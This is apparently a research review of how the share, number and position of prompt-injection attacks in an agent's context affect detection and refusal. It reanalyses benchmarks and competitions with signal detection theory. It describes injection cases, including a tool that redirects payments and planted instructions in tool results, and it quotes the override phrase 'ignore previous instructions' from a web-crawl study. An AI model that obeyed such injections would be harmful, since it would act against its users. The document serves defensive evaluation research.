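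In the paper, recall and precision for harmful sentences kept rising as the share of harmful content in the prompt increased to 50%. The abstract's statement that performance peaks at 25% applies only to macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Macro-F1 levelled off or fell after that because the models got worse at recognising harmless sentences.

The rise in precision could occur without any change in the models. The published figures imply that Llama-3, given single sentences from the hate-speech collection, detected 89% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. At those rates, its precision would be 7% if one sentence in 20 were harmful and 60% if half were.

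A change in the share of harmful sentences does not alter recall by arithmetic alone, so when recall rises with the share, the models must be treating harmful sentences differently depending on what surrounds them. This is evidence against the view that the gap between test and use is only arithmetic, at least for small models that judge many items in one context.

A rise in recall alone could come from a lower threshold or from better discrimination, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser do not report false-alarm rates for the long prompts. But their finding about the flagged share narrows the possibilities. If a model flags exactly as many sentences as are harmful, every miss must be matched by a false alarm. With a harmful share π and a detection rate D, the false-alarm rate is then

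F = π(1 − D)/(1 − π).

If the model flagged about as many sentences as were harmful, its false alarms roughly equalled its misses. When 5% of sentences were harmful, the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) could then be no more than about 5%, even if the model missed every harmful one. When half were harmful, the false-alarm rate would roughly equal the miss rate. For Llama-3 on hate speech, the miss rate was at least about 10%, because recall in the long prompts stayed below its single-sentence level of about 90%. The false-alarm rate therefore at least roughly doubled as the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%. Detections also rose, which means that the threshold for flagging a sentence fell.

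A falling threshold could explain nearly all of the pattern. The table shows a hypothetical judge whose d' is always 1.5 and who sets the threshold so that they flag as many sentences as there are harmful ones.

| Harmful share | Detection rate (equal to precision) | False-alarm rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.3% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 47% | 5.9% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 63% | 12% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 0.77 |

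Recall and precision both double although the judge's discrimination never changes, and macro-F1 has almost levelled off by a share of 25%. Macro-F1 does not fall here, but it did in some of the experiments, especially with long prompts and toxic comments. In those experiments, the models must also have discriminated a little worse at high shares or flagged too many sentences.

Macro-F1 is a poor guide to discrimination in any case. The results for single sentences from the hate-speech collection, converted here to false-alarm rates and d', show why:

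| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 58% | 1.1 | 0.60 |

Qwen has by far the best macro-F1 because its threshold is higher, but it separates hateful from harmless sentences no better than the other two.

Prompt length seems to affect discrimination. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that recall fell as prompts grew longer, even at the same harmful share. If the models still flagged about the right number of sentences, those extra misses came with extra false alarms, and only poorer discrimination can increase both. In a separate experiment, they added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, which lowered both recall and precision. That change makes the prompt longer and the harmful share smaller, so it could affect both discrimination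 and the threshold. A study that adds harmless emails to an inbox to make attacks rarer would have the same problem. Harmful sentences were also usually easier to detect near the beginning of the prompt.

All of this evidence is by analogy. An insult in a list is not written to make the model do anything, and the models were told to look for harmful sentences, whereas an agent sorting mail usually has another job to do. Random lists of sentences also lack the context that helps a reader judge a real message. Still, the experiment varies the in-context share directly, and the threshold shifts towards more flags when more of the context is harmful, as the suspicion view predicts.

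### Stated shares and labelled examples

Laubrock's study of German texts, in which most assistants overreacted to a stated share of AI-written texts, also tested directly whether the threshold and discrimination (d') move separately in language models. It calculated both for each version of the prompt, basing d' on how strongly a model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text, which does not depend on where the threshold lies. Laubrock then tried to move the threshold alone by changing the stated share or swapping the order of the two answers.

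The separation between the threshold and the ability to tell attacks apart held approximately. Raising the stated share of attacks from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons. In some of the others, the threshold could move little because several models gave the same answer to nearly every text. With the plain prompt, models gave one answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

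If an agent overreacts to the stated share of attacks, an operator who truthfully tells it that attacks are rare might remove most of its vigilance. In the worked example with a d' of 2, where misses and false alarms count equally, an ideal judge catches 84% of attacks when half the emails are attacks and 17% when 2% are. At 2%, a model that moved its threshold 1.3 times as far as it should, the smallest overreaction among the five assistants that overreacted, would catch only 6%. At 3.9 times, the largest overreaction, it would catch almost none.

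Some of the models were also poor at telling human writing from AI writing, which no change of threshold could fix. After its training as an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper texts, meaning it tended to judge human writing more AI-like than AI writing. Lowering the threshold of such a model adds false alarms faster than detections. Across the six model families, assistant training lowered d' by 0.34 on average.

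Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity reached a median d' of 1.35 on short chat messages, while most of the models' own answers scored near or below zero. The information needed for a correct answer was therefore present inside the models even though their answers often didn't reflect it, and the same could be true of an agent that fails to flag an attack.

Labelled examples in the context recovered part of the loss. Sixteen examples reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, but two examples hardly helped. A context full of attacks might likewise improve discrimination if something marks which items are attacks, such as a filter's warnings or the agent's own correct remarks, but the model can learn much less from unmarked attacks.

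What a model learns from labelled examples may not carry over to other material. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Its judgements of newspaper and textbook texts improved, but on chat messages it began to rank human writing as more AI-like than AI writing, because signs of AI authorship in news were signs of human authorship in chats. An agent that learned from planted web pages to recognise attacks could make the same kind of mistake with emails, although judging authorship is a different task from spotting attacks.

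### A network that did not widen the rare category

Albrecht and Spektor asked whether an artificial learner would widen a rare category as people do. They trained a long short-term memory network to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. This kind of network is older and much simpler than a language model, and it reads a sequence one item at a time, carrying a memory forward. In the training sequence they focused on, the numbers were evenly spread at first, and then 90% came from the lower half.

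On a balanced test, the network had an F1 score of 0.94 for both categories. On a test dominated by low numbers, it found every case in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one, while its AUROC was 0.96. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network favoured the majority category, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people. They expect any learner that minimises errors to do the same, since assigning a doubtful case to the common category is usually right.

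The 61% is weaker evidence of a moved threshold than it looks. The network's training labels came from a probability rule that puts some numbers just below the midpoint in the upper category. If the test labels followed the same rule, these numbers would make up about 40% of the upper category in the unbalanced test, where that category is rare, but only 7% in the balanced test. A network that always divided the numbers exactly at the midpoint would miss all of them, so it would find 60% of the upper category in the unbalanced test and 93% in the balanced one.

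The paper says it used the midpoint to define the true categories, but that would put only about 10% of the test cases in the rare category. It reports 161 out of 999 (about 16%), close to the 155 that the probability rule would produce. The network raised about one false alarm where a fixed division at the midpoint would be expected to raise seven, so its threshold may have risen slightly. The network showed no sign of widening the rare category.

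## Which part of the context carries the effect

An inbox with twenty-five planted emails has a higher share of attacks than an inbox with one, but it also contains more attacks in total, and the email just before the target attack is more likely to be an attack. The agent has probably written more remarks or refusals by then, and the inbox may be longer. Any of these differences could change how the agent treats the target attack, and they call for different remedies. For example, deleting the agent's earlier remarks from its context helps only if those remarks cause the effect.

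### Random batches

The most detailed attempt to separate the effects of different parts of a context is a study of judgements made in bulk. To save money, companies often put many items in one prompt and ask a model for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the verdict on one item depends on the others in the prompt. It used three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short student answers, and rating reviews from one to five stars. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times.

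Moving items to a new random batch changed 11–22% of the decisions about harm and grades. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Qwen3-4B, for instance, graded one student's answer correct when it stood alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings, an easy task for the five smaller models, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed.

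Judging comments in batches hardly changed accuracy. For the smaller models, batching changed the AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010, because some verdicts improved while others got worse. The threshold for flagging moved more in some models. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4 stayed at 48%. The comments were the same each time, so batching alone made two of the five models much less ready to flag. An experiment that compared emails judged alone with emails judged in an attack-filled inbox could not separate this shift from any effect of the attacks.

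Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item judged alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, so the effect was not just noise that averages out.

Xie and Alanwar then separated three features of a batch: the order of an item's neighbours, the item's own slot, and the batch's membership (which other items are in it). In one condition they kept an item in its slot and shuffled its neighbours. In others they shuffled the whole batch, or kept the item in its slot and replaced its neighbours. Much as in signal detection theory, they treated each decision as a hidden score that crosses a threshold. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores between batches came from each feature. The ranges cover the five models on harm and grading.

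| Feature of the batch | Share of the variation between batches |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 42–69% |
| Slot of the item | 9–32% |
| Membership | 1–25% (mean 15%) |
| Slot and membership in combination | −7% to 18% (mean 7%) |

A true share cannot be negative, so the −7% reflects estimation error. In a follow-up, the models graded every batch in nine orders, and membership's share was estimated at 11–22%. Reordering the same 25 items would therefore have produced most of the change seen from one batch to another.

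A small change in the hidden score can change many decisions, because many items lie near the threshold. If a model flags half of all items, and the context accounts for a fraction D of the variance in scores, two contexts give different decisions in a fraction

arccos(1 − D)/π

of cases. With D at 1% this is 4.5%, and with D at 10% it is 14.4%. A study of agents that counts only yes-or-no outcomes could thus report a large effect of context when the evidence the agent perceives has hardly changed.

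### Why random batches do not test the attack share

Xie and Alanwar drew all their batches from the same pool, so the share of harmful comments varied only by chance. If half the pool is harmful, the share among 24 random neighbours has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The share is then between 30% and 70% in about 95% of batches, and shares as extreme as 2% or 100% almost never occur.

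The share depends only on which items are in the batch, so the effect of membership limits the effect of the share within that range, but the limit is high. With mid-range values from the experiments, the context accounts for 15% of the variance in scores and membership for 17% of that, or about 2.6% of the total. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.16. If the share were responsible for all of it, a 10-point change in the share would move scores by 0.16 standard deviations, and going from 2% to 50% would move them by about 0.75, assuming the effect is linear.

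Deliberately changing the share of attacks could therefore have a large effect even if the random batch an item is placed in has only a small one. It could also have no effect, because neighbours in a batch also differ in topic, length and wording, and those differences could explain the small batch effect.

### Neighbouring texts and earlier verdicts

When a model judges the last of 25 comments, its context holds the other 24 comments and the 24 verdicts it has just written. Shuffling the neighbouring comments changed 4.0% of verdicts in the first slot, which the model writes before any others, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other slots tested. This suggests that the model's own earlier verdicts carry part of the effect.

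Xie and Alanwar checked this by stopping the model just before its verdict on a chosen item and replacing parts of its context with material from a second batch with different neighbours. On harm and grading, replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. Replacing both changed 9–22%, less than the sum of the two separate figures. One reason may be that a mismatch between verdicts and texts itself affects the model's decisions, which would make the separate figures somewhat too high.

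Two agents that have read the same fifty emails might therefore treat the next one differently because of what each wrote about the first fifty.

Earlier verdicts can also lead a model to repeat a label without inferring anything about attackers. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that examples in a prompt bias a model towards the labels that are most common among them and those that come last. An agent that has labelled 20 of 25 emails as attacks might then label the next one an attack simply because that is the usual answer. This majority-label bias is hard to tell from growing suspicion because both produce more detections and more false alarms. If the agent reads the same emails without labelling them, the bias should disappear, but Bayesian suspicion should remain.

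Shuffling a model's earlier verdicts changed 5–19% of decisions, even though the number of each label stayed the same, so the effect cannot depend only on which label is most common. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level, which does change the mix of labels, changed 8–54% of decisions. Both ranges include changes in either direction, so they do not establish that the models followed the majority label.

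People can show the opposite tendency. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires avoided streaks of the same decision.

### An earlier refusal and an earlier harmless question

A single earlier exchange, even a harmless one, can change whether a model refuses. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 borderline questions, each calling for one negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known of for years. The models answered each question ten times under each of four conditions: on its own, after a harmless question on the same topic, after an extreme request on another topic, and after an extreme version of the same request. The extreme requests were written to be refused, and the models mostly refused them. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, relative to asking the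 question on its own.

| Model | Compliance when asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
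| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance on the last five models. That drop alone is not good evidence that a refusal makes those models more cautious, because the harmless question also lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The question had about the same effect as the refusal on Haiku 4.5 and the two Gemini models, and nearly three times the refusal's effect on GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model on which the refusal lowered compliance noticeably more than the question did, by 6 points.

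A study of whether earlier attacks prime a model therefore needs a control in which harmless turns replace the attacks. Without one, researchers may attribute to the attacks an effect that any earlier turn would have. Jordan's control is not quite complete, because the harmless question shared the target's topic and the unrelated refusal did not. Jordan would need to add an unrelated harmless question to separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

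The control's result can also depend on the target requests. Jordan ran a second test with requests from public benchmarks that each model had refused on some attempts but not others. For the five models with at least 30 such requests, the published differences imply that a harmless question changed compliance by between −3 and +5 points, while an unrelated refusal lowered it by 5 to 28 points. In this test, the refusal itself seems to have made the models more cautious. Opus 5 complied about 17 points less often after an unrelated refusal, although it had complied 17 points more often in the first test. However, Jordan ran each request only once per model in each condition, and Opus 5 had only 30 requests, so the estimates are rough.

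All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. What the model wrote in the first turn seems to matter too. Opus 5 answered the smaller question 42% of the time after fully refusing the larger one, and at least 97% of the time when it had not fully refused, often because it had already supplied much of the ranking. But some questions may have been easier to answer in both forms.

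Neither test included clearly harmful targets, so a refusal is closer to a false alarm than to a detection. The results are therefore evidence about the models' thresholds for refusing, not about how well they recognise attacks.

### Suspicious words and unsafe neighbours

Having more suspicious words in a single harmless item also raises false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. One test used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injections, with 113 prompts in each group. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 prompts with one such word, 6 with two and 12 with three. Seven other guard models together raised 1, 2 and 13 false alarms, out of 791 judgements per group.

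These increases, except Granite Guardian's, are too small to rule out chance, and the groups contained different prompts. Like Cloudflare's test of misleading comments, this test varied the evidence inside an item, not what surrounds it.

In another test, Lek and colleagues paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked each guard model to judge only the response. The unsafe prompt raised the false alarm rate by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, and 13 to 14 for Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian. The increase was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built.

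One harmful item nearby had these large effects, but the guard models may have been judging the whole conversation rather than becoming more suspicious of the response they were asked about. Two other guard models, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, and their false alarms rose by less than half a point. An agent asked whether one email is hostile could similarly judge the inbox as a whole. If so, clearer instructions might remove the apparent increase in vigilance.

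### Judges that resist context

Some kinds of context have little effect on verdicts. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that judge whether prompts are safe. When they added short explanations of regional terms, the models kept their verdicts on more than 70% of prompts in a multilingual set. Explanations helped more with prompts containing slang or events too recent for the training data, raising the average F1 score by 0.06.

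Changing the rules had even less effect on the models' verdicts. Alloula and colleagues altered the written safety policy, for instance by declaring every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. In the multilingual set, the new policies required more than 15% of verdicts to change, but only about 5% did. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the share that changed. The models could evidently interpret the new policies, but their training on what counts as safe was hard to override.

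The context in these experiments consisted of explanations and policies rather than neighbouring attacks. Resistance to one kind of context does not imply resistance to another, since the models that responded most to explanations were not reliably the ones that responded most to new policies. A model could be unaffected by a warning in its system prompt and still respond to the twenty emails it has just read.

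Both this study and the work on batches suggest that context matters most where a model is already unsure. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a model's judgment of an item changed between batches 14–38% of the time if the model had been unsure when judging that item alone, compared with 6–21% for other items. A test of the attack share therefore needs subtle target attacks as well as crude ones.

### Length and position

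Adding attacks to an inbox usually makes it longer, and *When Refusals Fail* found that padding alone can shift an agent's refusal rate. *LongPIBench* compares how the same defences perform on long documents and on three older benchmarks that use short texts. With the SecInfer defence, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the short texts and 91% of the time on the long ones. With MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore injections, the rate rose from at most 1% to 78%.

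These benchmarks differ in more than length. With no defence, attacks succeeded 28–67% of the time on the older ones and 98% on the long documents, so the new tasks may simply be easier to attack. A controlled experiment in *LongPIBench* found that adding harmless text had an effect, but it could not show why. The extra text may dilute the signal that a defence relies on, or it may change the position of the injection relative to the user's instruction.

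An attack's position in the context can by itself affect whether it succeeds or is detected. In the code-review task, moving an injection from the first line to the last raised its success rate from 53% to 87%. Lek and colleagues varied the position of a harmful phrase in prompts padded with harmless filler, and several guard models became much worse at detecting it when it came early in a long prompt. Later text had more influence in both cases, which helped the attacker in the first and the defender in the second. However, the small models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested usually found harmful sentences more easily near the start. It is therefore hard to predict which way placing a target attack after many other items will bias the results.

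An attack's position also determines whether an agent reads it at all. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted one injection in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and had 20 tasks, each needing three calls. The last column of the table, calculated from Rashidi's counts, leaves out runs that ended before the agent reached the injection.

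| Call with the injection | Agent obeyed | Agent read it but did not obey | Agent finished first | Success rate once read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The overall success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, mainly because the agent had usually finished by then. Among runs that reached the injection, the rate fell much less between the first and second calls. It kept falling at later calls, which fits Zhang, Yu and Yang's suggestion that a history free of attacks protects an agent, but the later percentages rest on seven runs or fewer. In one of the two successes at the third call, the agent had in fact used the poisoned tool first. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the injection at any depth, partly because it used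 its tools sparingly.

The same problem could arise in an inbox full of attacks. An agent that stops work after noticing several planted emails, or is diverted by obeying one, may never open the target email. The attack success rate for the target would then fall even if the agent were no better at resisting the attack. A test has to record whether the agent read the target email, and ideally should ensure that it does.

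### What remains tied to the attack share

The evidence for separate effects is clearest for order, slot and the model's earlier verdicts, because Xie and Alanwar changed each of these while holding other parts of the context fixed. However, their models were judging batches of comments and student answers, not acting as agents that read planted instructions. Jordan partly separated the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of any earlier turn, and Rashidi's counts partly separate the effect of an injection's depth from the chance that the agent reads it.

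The number of attacks, their share and the length of the context are harder to pull apart, because the share is the number of attacks divided by the number of items. If all emails are equally long, no two inboxes differ in the attack share alone:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attacks in 50 emails and 25 in 50 | Length | Number and share |
| 5 attacks in 50 emails and 5 in 10 | Number | Length and share |
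| 5 attacks in 10 emails and 25 in 50 | Share | Length and number |

The experiment on the share of harmful sentences changed their number and share together, so either could explain its results. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues kept the number of harmful examples at four and added four benign ones, which lowered the attack success rate only slightly. Maskey and colleagues kept the pattern of documents the same and increased their number, and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmless questions. The last two results suggest that the number of attacks matters at least as much as their share. The large effects in many-shot jailbreaking also grow with the number of examples, but each of those examples includes a compliant answer.

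An agent's own responses raise the same difficulty, because each extra attack it reads also gives it another chance to refuse, comply or say nothing. Xie and Alanwar dealt with this by editing the model's verdicts while leaving the texts unchanged. An equivalent test for an agent would give it the same planted emails with different records of how it had handled them.

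## How common attacks are in benchmarks and in real use

Most cases in prompt-injection benchmarks contain an attack, but each case usually has at most one and starts with a fresh context, so the agent cannot react to how common attacks are across the test set. A few benchmarks put several attacks in one context.

### What the agent reads in a benchmark

The table compares four tests. Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the simulated applications on which Abbasi and colleagues later tried their detectors. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which attacks agents through their tools. The fourth test is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

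| Test | Attacked cases | Clean cases | Attacks in one context | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 97 | One injection, copied into every relevant slot | Parts of emails, files, web pages and messages |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | None | One | One field in one tool's response |
| SIREN | 959, plus 949 from AgentDojo | Run separately | One or more malicious tools | Tool descriptions, results and error messages |
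| Gray Swan competition | 271,588 attempts | None | One | A fixed part of one outside source |

AgentDojo creates its attacked cases by pairing every user task in an application with every attacker goal for that application. The office application has 40 tasks and 6 goals, so it has 240 attacked cases. If an evaluator runs every attacked and clean case in the benchmark once, 87% of the cases are attacked, but each case is a single task with its own context. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the benchmark does not yet cover users who give an agent several tasks in a row without a reset.

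One case can still contain several copies of an injection. AgentDojo's emails, files and web pages have slots for attack text. The attack code identifies which tools the user's task requires and puts the same injection into every slot in those tools' outputs, so an agent that has to read three web pages might read the same injection three times. The attack success rate counts cases, so it does not distinguish an agent that obeyed the first copy from one that ignored two copies and obeyed the third.

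The attacker's share of the text also varies between applications. In the Slack application, attackers control a significant fraction of what the tools return, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with about half across all four applications. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this degree of control may explain the higher success rate. But the Slack tasks also involve browsing the web and posting messages, so an instruction to post a phishing link is close to the agent's ordinary work.

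InjecAgent has the simplest design, combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case puts one attack in one tool response, always in a field that an outsider could edit, such as the text of a review but not its rating. The case begins as if the agent had already called the right tool, so the agent only has to decide what to do next. In one example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the tool returns a single review, which is the attack. Counted by item, the share of attacks in context is 100%, but the agent has seen no earlier attack that could have made it more suspicious or less resistant.

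Most of InjecAgent's agents were prompted not to use tools in ways that could harm the user. A warning like this could raise vigilance in every case, but without cases that contained no attack, Zhan and colleagues could not check whether it also caused false alarms.

Newer benchmarks have longer tasks but not necessarily more attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, with a clean and an attacked suite. Many tasks have several stages, so the benchmark can measure how attack success changes with the number of steps an injection has to persist through. By contrast, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the model's first turn after the injection, which arrives in the last tool result. An automated attacker can make thousands of such attempts, but each context contains only one.

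Even with clean cases, an evaluator can miss the false alarms that would matter most to users, where an agent rejects instructions it was supposed to follow. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in a tool's output does well on such tasks, because the agent never needs those instructions. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentPI, adds five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file.

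### VIGIL's test of attack density

Lin and colleagues varied the share of attacks in an agent's context. Their defence, VIGIL, checks an agent's planned actions against the user's request before the agent carries them out. In SIREN, the attack comes from a tool. For example, one payment tool's description cites an invented regulation and tells the agent to send the money to an "audit vault" instead of the user's friend.

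They define density as the ratio of malicious to benign tools in each case and describe it as increasing from 1:1 to 1:8, so the highest level presumably had eight malicious tools for each benign one. The malicious share of tools in context would then rise from 50% to 89%.

VIGIL's attack success rate stayed low at every density, while the share of tasks that the agent completed without obeying the attacker fell gradually. Lin and colleagues show the results for each level only as a graph. They print exact figures for SIREN at its standard density:

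| Agent | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, no defence | 73.8% | 16.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-max with VIGIL | 8.1% | 27.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 58.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with VIGIL | 12.0% | 18.5% | 40.8% |

Lin and colleagues did not repeat the density test with an undefended agent or any of the rival defences. They write that VIGIL avoids the collapse in completed tasks that is typical of other defences, but they have no comparison to support this at higher densities.

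VIGIL also removes much of the attack text before the planning model sees it. One component rewrites the tools' descriptions to remove commands, claims of urgency and threats, so the planner may see nine neutral descriptions instead of eight with such language and one without. On Qwen3-max at the standard density, removing this component raised the attack success rate from 8.1% to 24.2%, and removing the final check raised it to 45.1%. The low success rate at high density is a good reason to use VIGIL, but it is weak evidence about how a model reacts to many attacks, because VIGIL removes most of what the model would react to.

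Testing an undefended agent in the same way would not settle the question either, because its attack success rate could rise steeply even if the agent became no less resistant. An agent that picked a tool at random would choose a malicious one 50% of the time at the lowest density and 89% of the time at the highest. A test of vigilance would need to use the same malicious tool as the target attack at every density.

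### The Gray Swan competition

In Gray Swan's competition, every attempt was an attack. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nothing in the models' context showed that they were being attacked repeatedly. Each scenario begins with a prewritten conversation that ends with a document, email or web page containing one slot for the attacker's text. The agent then gets one turn, in which it may call several tools. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, but each time its context contained only the scenario's ordinary conversation and one planted text.

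For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026), a summary on Gray Swan's website, presents this as a sign that more effort always brings more successes. The result doesn't show whether thousands of attacks make a model more or less vigilant, because nothing carried over from one attempt to the next. Any trend had to come from the attackers. Attacks on several models began to succeed more often between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them.

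The success rate depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models. Removing the weak attacks raised the success rate about fivefold in the same scenarios, from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the selection included attacks that had originally beaten the model in question. If real attackers are less skilled or less persistent than the participants, success rates in real use will be lower, whatever the share of attacks.

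The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official success rate. But other rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading these rates as real-world attack frequencies.

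Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack agents in companies' production software.

### Injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the best estimate of how often an agent would meet an attack by chance. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

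The study's headline total of 15,387 injections includes another 3,312 that the researchers found by searching specifically for injections in two search engines for internet-connected servers. These cases help describe what injections look like but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

An agent that reads 50 random pages would meet at least one page with an injection with probability

1 − (1 − 1/124,000)^50 ≈ 0.04%,

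or about once in 2,500 sessions. It would meet two such pages in the same session only about once in 13 million. If injections were spread randomly over the pages that agents read, contexts with many attacks would practically never occur outside tests.

The search also shows that injections this rare are hard to detect. The phrases matched text on 20,350 pages, but 10,674 of those, more than half, contained no injection, even though the filter wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless page in 100,000. Google had the same difficulty in its own search of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild* (2026), where most of the initial matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

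One page in 124,000 is a lower bound on explicit injections. The search missed injections in images, most of those in languages other than English, and any with unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login, and a hostile site could show its injection only to AI agents. But many agents would never see some of the injections the search did find. About 45% of those in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but that does not appear in its text.

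Many of the injections were also not meant to harm anyone. Across the whole collection, about 4,100 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its answer. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Some injections had more than one purpose. Only 13, on 10 pages, tried to steal data. Even if all 10 pages were in the Common Crawl sample, they would make up only one in 120 million of its pages.

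Google's search found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests for AI systems to stay away, with a small number of malicious injections. Most were crude, and Google saw few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers had already published. Google gives no estimate of prevalence, but it found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Even if all injections became three times as common, the chance of meeting one in 50 random pages would still be about 0.12%.

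Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate matters when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many of those inputs are attacks. At a 0.5% success rate, an agent that read 5,000 attacks a day would be compromised about 25 times a day. If it read 5,000 random web pages a day instead, it would meet an injection about once every 25 days and be compromised about once every 14 years.

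Tests with real injections suggest that 0.5% is a reasonable figure for this calculation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 13 models on summarising pages that contained 100 of the injections it had found, with each page in four formats. Closed-source models followed the injection in 0.6% of trials. Small open models followed it in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, which hides the signs that an injection was invisible to human readers.

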